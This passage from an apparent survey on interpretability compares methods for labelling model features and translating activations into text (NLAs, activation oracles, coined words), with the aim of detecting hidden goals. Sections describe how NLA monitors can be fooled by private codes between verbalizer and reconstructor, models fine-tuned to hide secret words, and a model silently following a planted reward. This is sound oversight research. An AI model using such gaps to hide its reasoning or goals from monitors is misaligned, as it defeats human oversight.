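Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested 18 methods for scoring labels. They made correct labels too broad by marking random extra inputs as fitting, until about twice as many fitted, and too narrow by unmarking half of the inputs that fitted. A sound score should fall in both cases. When the labels were too broad, correlation over ordinary samples fell for 99.9% of the neurons, but correlation over a mixture of top and random examples fell for only 60%. Only five of the methods reliably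 passed both tests.

Replacing the predicting model with people who see only the strongest examples doesn't solve the problem, because their ratings measure only recall. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) put the cost of rating one label against every image in a dataset at about $600. They cut the cost of a comparable evaluation about 150-fold by choosing the most informative images and allowing for raters' mistakes.

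### Limits of the example passages

The examples may also come from too narrow a range of text. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) tested this with 300 sentences in English, Russian and Serbian. Serbian uses both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, and a fixed rule converts one into the other without loss. A feature that responds only to meaning should therefore respond identically to both versions of a sentence.

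Karne chose features of Gemma-3-27B that were active on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, and whose labels described content rather than grammar or spelling. The table gives the percentage of cases in which such a feature was inactive on another version of the same sentence.

| Layer | English, reworded | Russian original | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
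| 16 | 14.8 | 16.6 | 20.8 | 21.3 |
| 31 | 9.2 | 13.7 | 20.4 | 22.6 |
| 40 | 9.1 | 15.6 | 22.2 | 25.9 |
| 53 | 7.3 | 15.4 | 25.6 | 34.6 |

A feature labelled "Olympic athletes", for example, activated on every version of a sentence about a Polish skier except the Cyrillic one. An investigator could not have learned this from the label. A feature labelled "deception" could have a similar gap, and someone using it to monitor a model might then miss deception in the languages the model handles least well.

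The gap between English and Serbian is probably exaggerated, because the selection favoured features that work in English and Russian. The gap between the two Serbian alphabets doesn't have this problem. However, Karne recorded activations only at the last token of each sentence, so a feature that was active only earlier in the sentence counted as silent.

The results were also almost the same when Karne included features whose labels did not describe content. The numbers therefore measure how far the features generalise more than how well the labels are worded. If the describing model was given only English examples, it could hardly have mentioned these limits.

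### Features that mix several patterns

Sometimes no short label could succeed because the feature responds to several unrelated things. Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, developed four measures to help separate this problem from others:

- Clarity measures whether text written to fit the label activates the feature more than random text does. If p is the probability that it does, clarity is |2p − 1|, so a useless label scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1.
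- Responsiveness measures whether natural passages that fit the label activate the feature more than those that don't.
- Purity measures whether the strongest activations occur only on passages that fit the label.
- Faithfulness measures how much more often the model writes about the labelled concept when researchers change the feature's activation.

A label that describes only one of a neuron's several patterns can have high clarity and low purity. Puri and colleagues found many neurons with labels like this in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Selecting the 10% of labels that best predicted activations barely improved clarity or responsiveness and made purity worse. Evidently, a label that predicts a neuron's main pattern can score high even if it ignores the others.

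Sparse autoencoders are supposed to separate such patterns, and they seem to help. In Gemma-2-2b, average purity was 0.69 for dictionary features and 0.61 for neurons. But clarity was lower for the features, at 0.57 compared with 0.67 for neurons. Puri and colleagues say this is because it is hard to describe features precisely enough to write text that activates them.

### What a feature does to the output

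Most labels describe the inputs that activate a feature and leave out how the feature affects behaviour. Such labels can mislead. In the maze network, for example, channel 121 could have been labelled "cheese is up", but "go up" described it better. For an investigator looking for a goal, a feature's effect on behaviour may matter more than what activates it.

Huang and colleagues tested whether labels identified neurons that affected GPT-2 XL's answers. One prompt asked for the year after a given year. If a neuron carries the year, copying its activation from a prompt about 2000 into a prompt about 2023 should change the answer from 2024 to 2001. On most tasks, neurons selected by their labels' scores changed the answers no more often than random neurons. Neurons selected because their activity closely followed the relevant words had much more influence, so the network contained better candidates.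 But the researchers found no task on which changing a single neuron was enough.

Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, built labels from a feature's effects instead. Their simplest method takes the feature's dictionary vector v and computes

w = W × LayerNorm(v)

where LayerNorm is the model's final rescaling step and W is the matrix that converts activations into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The highest entries of w show which tokens the feature promotes, and the lowest show which it suppresses. A describing model then writes a label from these lists. A second method amplifies the feature on random prompts and lists the tokens whose scores change most.

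Researchers tested the labels by generating one set of texts while amplifying the labelled feature and two sets while amplifying other features. A judging model then tried to pick the set that matched the label, with a one-in-three chance of guessing correctly. For one group of features in Gemma-2, the judge was right 49% of the time when labels were based on passages that activate the feature, 57% when they were based on tokens the feature promotes, and about 66% when they combined the sources of evidence. Labels based on activating passages were usually better than those based on promoted tokens at predicting which inputs activate a feature, but combining the sources generally improved these predictions too.

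One feature in the study was active on text about competition in business (its input description) and promoted words about war (its output description). Together, the two descriptions suggest trade wars and bidding wars, which neither conveys alone. In a sample of 100 features, the input and output descriptions were similar for 41, complemented each other like this for 23, and had no clear relation for 13. For the other 23, the output description was more general. The sample included only features whose descriptions had passed both tests, so disagreement may be more common among the rest.

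Output descriptions can also help when no known passage activates a feature. In some Gemma-2 dictionaries, up to 29% of features were never active on the reference text. Gur-Arieh and colleagues wrote prompts using the tokens these features promoted or suppressed. The prompts activated 62% of the features sampled from the model's main stream of activations, but only 9% of those sampled from its feed-forward layers. Most of the successful prompts were a start marker and a single token, so it is unclear whether these features do anything in ordinary text.

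The method describes a feature through tokens in the model's vocabulary, which is a limitation for unnamed concepts. The researchers expect the method to struggle with anything that words don't naturally express, such as a position in a text.

### The pull of familiar words

A describing model may also find the right pattern but label it with a word that is too general or slightly wrong. Puri and colleagues examined a feature that responds to the idiom of having something "under one's belt" but was labelled "belt". Passages that activated the feature contained the word, so responsiveness and purity were high. But when a model wrote new text about belts, the feature mostly did not activate, so clarity was low.

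Vague wording makes such errors harder to detect. Huang and colleagues found that more than 30% of the labels from the original OpenAI project contained the phrase "related to". The label "pizza and related food items" could cover all Italian food or only pizza toppings, so an investigator could count a feature's activity on olives either for or against it.

Puri and colleagues also found that, with the same labelling method, average clarity fell from 0.57 for a dictionary of about 16,000 features to 0.46 for one of about 65,000. They suggest that a larger dictionary divides concepts more finely, which makes each one harder to put into words. If so, labelling would get harder as dictionaries approach the distinctions that the network makes. But larger dictionaries might also contain more features that don't represent anything coherent.

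None of these experiments shows directly that describing models are biased toward familiar concepts. A direct test could use artificial features that follow known rules, such as "a colour word within five words of a number". Researchers could make some rules familiar and others strange, match them for length, and compare how often the describing model identifies each kind. They would also need to show it passages on which the strange rule and its nearest familiar substitute give different results.

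### Faults in the dictionary

The label can also be poor because the dictionary has divided the network's activations badly. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the dictionary's faults from the describing model's. Three experts examined features from one layer of Gemma-2-9b, along with labels that three language models had written for them. Each expert made between 138 and 168 judgements by hand, and classifiers then extended each expert's judgements to all 16,384 features.

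| Diagnosis | Share of features, across the three experts |
|---|---|
| The labels fit | 45–51% |
| The active passages have no coherent pattern | 43–46% |
| The labels miss a pattern in spelling or context | 5–9% |
| Two features divide one concept arbitrarily | Under 0.4% |

Features with no coherent pattern made up 84–89% of the failures for each expert. Kim and colleagues conclude that retraining the dictionary would help more than improving the prompts.

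The exact shares are uncertain. One of the researchers, with help from Claude Opus 4.8, made a reference set of 233 features to check the diagnoses. The experts' judgements scored 0.60–0.65 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, while the classifiers' extensions scored 0.23–0.29. The reference set contained many difficult cases, which may have made the classifiers look worse than they were. The experts' final diagnoses found at most 44% of the arbitrary splits in the reference set, so such splits are probably more common than the table suggests.

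Automatic scores were much worse at detecting incoherent features. A simple rule based only on these scores recognised 10% of them and classified 58% as having good explanations.

Arbitrary splits between features are hard to notice because each label can be accurate on its own. One feature appeared to be active on every word beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", except "state", which activated a different feature. Anyone using the first feature to detect the prefix would miss "state", one of the most common words that begin with it.

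A goal could be divided in the same way. If ten features each responded to a different situation in which a system pursues the goal, all ten labels could be correct and still omit it. The poor reconstructions of GPT-4's activations suggest that a dictionary may also lack the relevant feature, and better labels can't recover a missing feature.

### What a low score can reveal

Suppose that in the invented example, the 20 active passages without apologies had nothing visibly in common with the other active passages. The label "apologies" would still have 40% precision and 50% recall, whether the feature was partly noise, mixed apologies with several other things, or represented one concept that nobody has a word for.

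The experts who worked with Kim and colleagues had seen at most 20 active passages when they decided that a feature had no coherent pattern, and they spent about a minute on each feature at that stage. They would probably put an unnamed concept in the same category as noise. One expert nearly did this with a familiar concept, rejecting the description "missing" because few passages seemed to fit, then looking again and noticing phrases such as "citation omitted".

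One reply is that better labelling would remove much of the problem. Puri and colleagues measured several improvements, mostly on dictionary features of Gemma-2-2b:

| Change | Clarity before | Clarity after |
|---|---|---|
| From publicly available labels to labels made with better prompts and cleaner text | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| From no worked examples in the prompt to 20 | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| From 5 active passages to 50 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
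| From a very small describing model (Llama-3.2-1B) to GPT-4o | 0.39 | 0.61 |

Much of the loss in published labels is therefore avoidable, so a low score is weak evidence of an unnamed concept until someone has tried these improvements. OpenAI also found that scores rose when GPT-4 looked for counterexamples to a label and revised it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suspect that longer labels help too, by making it easier to write text that activates a feature, but they did not test length separately.

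All four improvements ended at an average clarity of about 0.6. If a feature scored 0.6, random text would activate it at least as strongly as text written to fit its label about a fifth of the time. The average probably combines some excellent labels with some useless ones. Describing models have become much stronger since GPT-4o, so 0.6 is not necessarily the limit. But better descriptions of inputs did little to improve faithfulness, which stayed between 0.16 and 0.19 in most of these comparisons.

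A more informative check would compare labels with examples. One group of people or models would see only the label, and another would see only a varied set of passages, some that activate the feature and some that don't. Both groups would then predict the feature's activity on new passages, including near misses. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* mentions an earlier study of vision networks in which people made such predictions from example images alone.

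If the group with examples does much better, people can learn the pattern but the label doesn't convey it. In the lateness example, someone who had seen the delayed trains and overdue bills would predict better than someone who had read "apologies", and would probably soon suggest "late". If the group with examples still did better after many attempts at a longer description, the feature would be a good candidate for a concept that people can recognise but not name.

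If neither group can predict the feature, researchers must still distinguish noise from a pattern that nobody can see. They could adapt Karne's method and reword every passage that activates the feature, along with some that don't. If the feature stays active on most of the first set but rarely activates on the second, it is responding to something in the content. Researchers could also sort the passages that activate it into clusters and label each one. If three short labels joined by "or" predict the feature well, it is probably a mixture. If not, amplifying the feature may show how it affects the model's output, even if researchers still can't explain what activates it.

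These checks all require passages that researchers choose or write for the purpose. One expert in the study by Kim and colleagues asked for a way to type in new text and see whether a feature became active.

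## Translating whole activations into sentences and measuring the loss

Automated labels cover one dictionary feature at a time, so a goal that is absent from the dictionary or split across several features may never get a label. In May 2026, Anthropic introduced natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which need no dictionary. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe a whole activation in a few short passages and a second to rebuild the activation from that text alone. The difference between the original and rebuilt activations measures how much the translation lost. An investigator can read the text without first suspecting a particular goal, although the text must still use existing words.

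### How the round trip works

Both halves of an NLA begin as copies of the language model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation h in a slot where it would normally receive a word, and writes a text z. The reconstructor reads z, without seeing h or the original input, and outputs a vector AR(z). Training minimises the average squared distance between the two vectors:

L = average of ‖h − AR(z)‖²

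The average covers one layer's activations on a large body of text. The researchers scale every activation to length 1.

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer affects the error only through the words it writes, so it learns by reinforcement. It writes several texts for each activation and becomes more likely to write texts like those that lead to good reconstructions.

This loss does not require readable English. Unprepared copies of the model wrote nonsense because they had never been given an activation in place of a word, and in some early runs the text became garbled while the reconstruction improved. The researchers therefore train the verbalizer and reconstructor on summaries first. Claude Opus 4.5 reads a passage that stops at a random point and lists the four or five features a language model would most need to predict what comes next. The verbalizer learns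 to write this summary from the activation at the stopping point, and the reconstructor learns to recover the activation from the summary. Later training penalizes the verbalizer for drifting far from this way of writing.

Claude is given the passage but not the activation, so its summaries are guesses about what the model is thinking. An NLA therefore starts out with Claude's idea of what is worth mentioning.

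### The reconstruction score

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always outputs h̄ scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1. If the activations have a variance of 0.5 and the reconstruction error is 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.70.

NLAs typically score 0.3 to 0.4 after learning from the summaries, and those in the paper reached 0.6 to 0.8 by the end of training. The score grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each further gain of the same size takes more steps than the last. For the open model Gemma-3-27B, raising the score from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors.

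### How a goal can disappear from a good reconstruction

Suppose the variance is again 0.5, and the direction representing a goal accounts for 2% of it, or 0.01. A reconstructor could recover everything else exactly and always fill in the average value along the goal direction. Its error would be 0.01 and its FVE would be 0.98, even though the text contained no information about the goal. At an FVE of 0.70, the text could lack all information about any direction that accounts for up to 30% of the variance.

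A goal could easily account for only a small share of the variance, because the variance is an average over ordinary text. For example, a goal direction with a value of 0 on 99% of inputs and 0.3 on the rest has a variance of 0.3² × 0.01 × 0.99, or about 0.0009, which is less than 0.2% of the total. But when the goal is active, it makes up 9% of the activation's squared length.

A goal that the model represents identically on every input contributes no variance. The reconstructor can add it to every vector by default, so mentioning it in the verbalizer's output doesn't improve the reconstruction. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (Zhang and Turner, 2026) shows that training can remove a constant sentence. Zhang and Turner ended every one of Claude's summaries with a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage. The verbalizer learned to repeat the sentence, but reinforcement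 learning removed it completely within 100 iterations. They reasonably count this as a sign of robustness, since the sentence was irrelevant. However, a true sentence that applied equally to every activation would also take up words without improving the reconstruction, so training would presumably remove it too.

A small component of a vector can have a large effect on a model's behaviour. Anthropic researchers tested this in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), using vectors that represent concepts such as a sport. They split each vector into a word-related part, built from a few directions that make the model likely to say particular words, and a remainder. The word-related part typically accounted for 6–7% of the vector's variance. Swapping one concept's word-related part for another's brought the new concept into the model's five most likely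 answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when the remainders were swapped.

The researchers rescaled both parts to the same size before exchanging them, so the experiment shows that some directions have much more influence than others of equal length, but not how much influence the small part has at its natural size. It also concerns what a model reports rather than what it pursues. Still, it clearly shows that variance can be a poor guide to influence, and FVE measures only variance.

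Training can improve the FVE while making the explanations less useful. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tracked scores on several tests over 500 training iterations on Qwen3-8B. Every score rose sharply in the first 100 iterations. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the explanations became worse at revealing how the model had solved a maths problem and which historical period a text came from. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found that scores on their own tests improved with training, so the effect seems to depend on what the investigator wants to know.

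### Why the missing variance is not the inexpressible part

When an NLA reaches an FVE of 0.70, the missing 30% could have several causes besides the limits of what language can express about the model's representations, including unfinished training. Zhang and Turner's NLA for Qwen2.5-7B reached 0.70 with 20,000 documents, while Anthropic's had reached 0.75 with 100,000.

The text is also short. Zhang and Turner allowed 150 tokens for an activation of 3,584 numbers. Even if each token could be any of the roughly 150,000 in Qwen's vocabulary, the text would carry at most about 2,600 bits, less than one bit per number. Readable English carries far fewer, so some loss is inevitable however expressive the language. Part of the variance may also be noise that doesn't affect the model's behaviour, and the reconstructor may fail to convert an accurate sentence into the right vector.

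Bazzani and Mossing give three reasons why useful information may not appear in the text. It may be absent from the activation, it may contribute too little to reconstruction for training to reward it, or the verbalizer may not yet have learned to report it. A fourth possible reason is that no words fit the concept. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues similarly speculate that some information may be "unverbalizable", and give the example of a model that can't describe the trigger for its own hidden behaviour. They don't know how much this limits NLAs. Longer texts and longer training would help separate these causes, but if FVE stopped rising, the remaining error would still mix noise with whatever language could not express.

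### Hidden codes

The part of an activation that an NLA recovers may not come from the meaning of its words, because the two models train together and could develop a private code. To check for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their passages or translated them into French before giving them to the reconstructor. The FVE fell only slightly, and the drop didn't grow during training. Compressing each explanation into two or three sentences, or removing its contradictions, lowered the FVE much more, but those changes also remove information.

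These tests are good evidence against codes that depend on exact phrasing or order, but they could miss a code that consistently misuses the meanings of words. For example, if the verbalizer described every reward as a penalty and the reconstructor had learned to reverse this, translating the description into French would preserve the error.

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves that no reconstruction score can rule this out. Let σ be any one-to-one rewriting of texts, such as one that swaps "reward" and "penalty". If the verbalizer writes σ(z) instead of z, and the reconstructor undoes the swap before reading, the rebuilt vector is

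AR(σ⁻¹(σ(z))) = AR(z)

The score is the same, but a person now reads the opposite claim. The proof doesn't show that training produces such codes, and a wholesale swap is unlikely because training starts from plain summaries. Denamganaï also tested one NLA's reconstructor on texts from another NLA, and for Qwen2.5-7B it did about as well as the reconstructor originally paired with those texts. For Gemma-3-12B, the original reconstructor did somewhat better, but only when the texts kept their original wording.

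### False claims

NLA explanations contain many false statements about the input. In one example from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the explanation of a text about Korean historical records names a source that the text never mentions. Zhang and Turner trained a second NLA, starting from deliberately false summaries, to try to find out how false an explanation can be and still allow reconstruction. They also give figures for Anthropic's NLA for Claude Opus 4.6.

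| NLA | FVE | Claims judged true of the input |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary summaries | 0.70 | 7.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, false summaries | 0.68 | 0.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.61 | 64% of themes, 28% of named entities, 24% of details |

The Opus results come from a different judging procedure, so they are only roughly comparable with the others. But the two Qwen models differ about tenfold in accuracy but hardly at all in FVE. One likely reason is that even the false summaries usually quoted the passage's last word correctly. An NLA that started only from the part of each summary about the last word still reached an FVE of 0.67.

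Reinforcement learning reduced the share of true claims in the ordinary Qwen NLA's explanations from 21% after the summary stage to 7.6%. For Anthropic's NLAs, the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat. On average, removing a true claim from an explanation hurt reconstruction more than removing a false one, but the difference was too noisy for checking individual claims.

Bazzani and Mossing reduced false claims by adding a reward for statements that a judge could verify against the input. They applied it only for the last 50 iterations because longer use made the explanations vague and full of hedges. This reward can't directly correct claims about a model's goals because no judge can verify them from the input.

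### What a near miss does to an unnamed goal

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading explanations for their themes, and trusting a specific claim more when it recurs across neighbouring tokens. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic's summary for general readers, adds that the company's researchers try to confirm findings by other methods before fully trusting them. This is sensible advice for deciding what to investigate. But themes are more reliable partly because broad claims are easier to get right, and an investigator needs a narrow claim to predict what a system will do.

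The invented agent collects items whose hidden quantity q exceeds 0.5. The description "It selects objects by a physical property" might be true as a theme, but it is too vague to predict which objects the agent will take. "It selects red objects" is specific enough, but it is wrong for half of all items once colour varies independently of q. If q has no name, the verbalizer can't make a short claim that is both specific and true. Checking whether a claim recurs across tokens wouldn't expose the error, because the same representation could well prompt "red", the nearest familiar word, as reliably as a correct one.

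Denamganaï used ordinary conversations to test whether a language model could read an explanation of one activation and pick the true account from versions with one or two altered claims. On a scale where 0 is the score with an unrelated explanation and 100% is perfect, the model scored 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma. When given the conversation itself, it scored 92–100%. The explanations were much more useful for identifying which of several different conversations an account described.

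This test may be somewhat unfair to NLAs, because a single activation near the end of a conversation need not contain every detail. A linear probe on the activation did little better than the explanations. In another experiment, the models answered multiple-choice questions that came with a hint, and Denamganaï reran each question without the hint to establish whether it had caused the answer. A linear probe could detect the hint's influence in the activation, but the explanations never mentioned the hint.

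Bazzani and Mossing ran a similar test on Qwen3-8B and found no improvement with further training. They suggest that the activations may contain little information about what the model would have done without a hint. Denamganaï's probe makes that less convincing as a general explanation, although the two studies used different models and read them at different points. An NLA's failure to mention a goal is therefore weak evidence that the goal is absent.

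Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that this gap is built into the method, because a description can identify an activation without correctly explaining what it does. In their example, an explanation includes both the observation that a state responds to words like "sorry" and the claim that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the mention of "sorry". If so, the claim about purpose, which is what an investigator looking for a goal most wants to know, could be false without lowering the score.

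### Reading the model or retelling its input

An NLA could also produce plausible text by inferring the input and paraphrasing it. *Do Natural Language Interpretability Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, a 2026 machine-learning conference paper, reports that methods with no access to the model's internals can match methods for verbalizing activations on existing benchmarks. A goal is a property of the model, so an investigator needs evidence that the text reflects more than the input.

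*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes four base models, each with three copies fine-tuned to hide a secret word ("moon", "ship" or "snow"). The explanations of their activations named the secret word at 14% to 27% of positions. The three copies of each base model processed the same prompt, so the differences between their explanations must have come from the models rather than the prompt.

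In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) subtracted the original model's activations from those of a fine-tuned copy and put the difference into words. This revealed the secret word for most of their models. The same subtraction could help with a goal that accounts for only 2% of the variance, since most of what the two models share would cancel and the goal would make up much more of the remainder. However, the method requires a version of the model without the goal. The secrets were also all common English words, so the results don't show how an NLA would describe something that has no word.

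### Steering by editing the text

Since the reconstructor turns text into activations, researchers can also edit an explanation and see whether the model's behaviour follows. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it". The explanation at the line break suggested that the model was planning to rhyme with "rabbit". They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout, with matching changes such as "carrots" to "cheese", and computed

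Δ = AR(edited text) − AR(original text)

They then rescaled Δ and added it to the model's activation at the line break. The steering worked about half the time, and "mouse" and "house" were about equally common as the new endings. Some completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

"Rabbit" disappeared only when the added vector was large, at least half as long as the activation. Replacing the activation with the one rebuilt from the edited text had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it worked on Claude Haiku 3.5 at a layer where earlier research had located the planning. The edit contained the word "mouse", so the vector may simply have made that word more likely.

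A second experiment avoids this last problem. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but its instructions included a line of code that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then edited the explanations to say that even numbers were penalized, and added the resulting vector at a single token of the instructions. Odd answers became more common than with a random vector, and every answer was still a number.

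Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the explanation captured the model's belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld offer a weaker reading, in which the vector carries the content of the edit and the model responds as it would if told in a prompt that even numbers are penalized. The state might then be a belief, a record of the instructions or a leaning towards certain answers, and steering would affect each in the same way. The original behaviour was also fragile, and the researchers struggled to reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

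Steering results also call for caution because a model can learn to turn sentences into steering vectors without anyone having read an activation first, as the earlier system HyperSteer does. A useful control would give the reconstructor two human-written sentences, one saying that even numbers are rewarded and the other that they are penalized. If the difference between the two reconstructed activations steered the model just as well, the experiment would show that the reconstructor can interpret the sentences, but it would provide little evidence that the verbalizer had read the activation correctly.

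Even a successful edit can support the wrong name for a goal. Suppose someone trained an NLA on the invented agent's activations in the first room, where red items usually have high q and the others usually don't. A reconstructor that minimises squared error learns the average activation for each text. Changing "not red" to "red" in the text therefore produces the same misleading "redness vector" as subtracting group averages. That vector affects collecting only because it includes the agent's representation of high q. The agent would collect more items after the edit, which would seem to confirm that it seeks red things.

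### Models that answer questions about activations

Activation oracles are language models that receive an activation and a question, such as whether the model believes it is being tested. Researchers train them on questions with known answers, for example about an instruction the model received earlier. They are convenient for investigators who already have a hypothesis. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) reports that, among other problems, the oracles give vague or invented answers, and that it is hard to tell whether an oracle has merely inferred the input text. Four changes to the training made the oracles more pleasant to use but only marginally more capable.

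Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording a question could shift their oracles' scores by about ten percentage points in either direction. They also found the oracles' invented answers harder to recognise than an NLA's, because the question suggests a plausible answer. An unexpected idea is stronger evidence when an NLA mentions it without prompting. In their example, a model answered an English message in Russian. The NLA's explanations described the user as a Russian speaker long before the reply, which led the researchers to faulty training data, and nobody would have known to ask about it.

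An oracle can also answer an open request. Denamganaï asked an oracle for Gemma-3-12B to "Describe this text" and gave its answers to the same judge. The judge scored 19% with these answers and about 25% with the NLA's explanations, though the oracle had not been trained on that request. When the question is specific, the investigator supplies the concept. An investigator might ask an oracle whether each training item in the invented room was red. Like the redness probe, the oracle could read only q and still be right about 18 of the 20 items, so the investigator would have no reason to ask about q.

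## Coining a word for a concept that has none

Natural language autoencoders and activation oracles can describe an activation only in words that already exist. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that this will not be enough. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People and machines divide the world into different concepts.
2. To understand a machine, people need to refer to its concepts.
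3. Existing words refer to human concepts.
4. People therefore need new words, or neologisms, for the machine's concepts.

### How far the argument goes

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim assume that machine concepts differ from human ones. One of their examples is a move by the Go program AlphaGo in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol. The move surprised expert players and may have come from a pattern people had not thought of. They also expect the machine's versions of ordinary concepts to differ from ours. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) reports a small case of this. Units that seemed to mean "begins with this letter" also covered 25–90% of tokens with the letter in second place but not first, compared with 3–27% of tokens with it in neither place.

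But "has the letter near the start" describes those units fairly well, so a machine's concept can differ from the nearest human one and still have a short description in ordinary words.

Another way to look for unfamiliar concepts is to train a model that predicts an outcome using only concepts people have listed. *Concept frustration* (2026) notes that such a model may be less accurate than an unrestricted one if the outcome depends on concepts missing from the list. But the missing concept might be a familiar one that nobody listed.

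People may not need to have a word for a machine's concept to learn it. The grandmasters in Schut and colleagues' study learned from examples that had no names, and *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes how Go players improved after AlphaGo by breaking away from traditional strategies. A word is more useful once several people want to discuss what they have learned and check that they mean the same thing.

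The strongest objection to coining a word is that a long description in existing words may work just as well. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim accept that such a description may exist for any concept, but reply that it would be cumbersome. Their example is that someone without the word "house" would have to describe a house every time, and could not form "houseboat". This is a good reason to coin a word when people already understand the description it would abbreviate. In the hardest of the three cases of namelessness, the concept has no usable description, so a new word would have nothing to abbreviate.

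A word can help a language model more than its definition does. In *Skill Neologisms*, Berthon, Astorga and van der Schaar (2026) gave models three worked examples of a logical operation on short strings of bits. Adding the name "XOR" improved accuracy much more than adding a written definition did. For "XNOR", which is about 15 times rarer in print, neither the name nor the definition helped. The name "XOR" probably helped because it appeared in many contexts in the models' training data. A model has no such examples of a newly coined word until someone supplies them.

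A new name can also guard against confirmation bias. OpenAI found a "sentiment neuron" whose activity correlated with a text's sentiment. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim would prefer a new label for its concept, as a reminder that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways not yet discovered. An investigator in the invented room would have been wise to avoid the name "redness vector" for the same reason. But a feature's index number gives the same protection, so this benefit doesn't require a new word.

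### Fitting a new word to examples

A language model stores a vector, called an embedding, for each token in its vocabulary. To add a word, researchers add one embedding and train only that. In Mistral 7B, this means training 4,096 numbers and leaving about seven billion unchanged. The model therefore behaves exactly as before on any prompt without the word.

Each training example has a prompt x that includes the new word, a preferred response y⁺ that shows the concept, and a rejected response y⁻ that does not. Let r(y) be the amount by which training has raised the log probability of response y. The loss that Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, use is then

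L = −log σ(β[r(y⁺) − r(y⁻)]) − log σ(βr(y⁺))

where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^−u) and β is a constant. The first term falls as training favours the preferred response over the rejected one. The second discourages a solution in which both become less probable and the rejected one merely falls faster.

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim first tried the method on response length. They asked the language model Gemma for answers within a given length range, such as 600 to 1,000 words, and it never met the constraint on their test questions. When they replaced "ensure" in the request with a new word trained on answers of the right length, many more responses met the constraint.

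Researchers trained another word to make Gemma's responses more varied, and tested it by having the model guess a hidden number from 1 to 9. Random guessing has a 69% chance of finding the number within ten tries, since 1 − (8/9)¹⁰ = 0.69. Gemma usually guessed 5 or 7, so its chance was only about 20% even after 100 tries. With the new word in the prompt, its guesses became more varied and its chance of success rose sharply.

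Both words improved control over the model, but people already understood length and variety.

### Asking the model what the word means

In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained new words for seven concepts on a small version of Gemma, using 2,100 examples for each concept that showed the word in use but never described it. They then asked the model what each word meant, which they call self-verbalization.

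To get a long description, they asked the model twelve questions and had a stronger model condense the replies into one instruction. They also asked for one-word synonyms. They tested each description or synonym by putting it in the prompt in place of the new word and checking whether the behaviour stayed the same, a method they call plug-in evaluation.

The table shows the effect on 100 new questions. A score of 0% means the model behaved as usual, and 100% means its responses matched the training examples on the chosen measure.

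| Concept | New word | Long description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusals | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

On average, the long descriptions did nearly as well as the trained words, which supports the objection that existing words may be enough, at least for concepts that people already have. Plain instructions also did well in Park and colleagues' replication on Mistral 7B. They closed 94.8% of the gap for short answers, compared with 95.5% for the new word, and 85.7% for child-friendly answers, compared with 69.2%.

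A description can score high without being accurate, because the measure can't distinguish a believable error from gibberish. The examples for "wrong answers" came from a request for factually wrong or otherwise flawed responses. The long description was an instruction to reply often with a random word or string of characters. This produces wrong answers, and the score of 127% means that they were even more wrong than the examples.

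Plug-in evaluation also needs a measure of the concept, and researchers could choose one here because they knew what each word was for. For an unnamed concept, they could collect the model's responses to the new word, then calculate how probable those same responses are when the description replaces the word. If the description leaves out part of the concept, some of the responses should become less probable.

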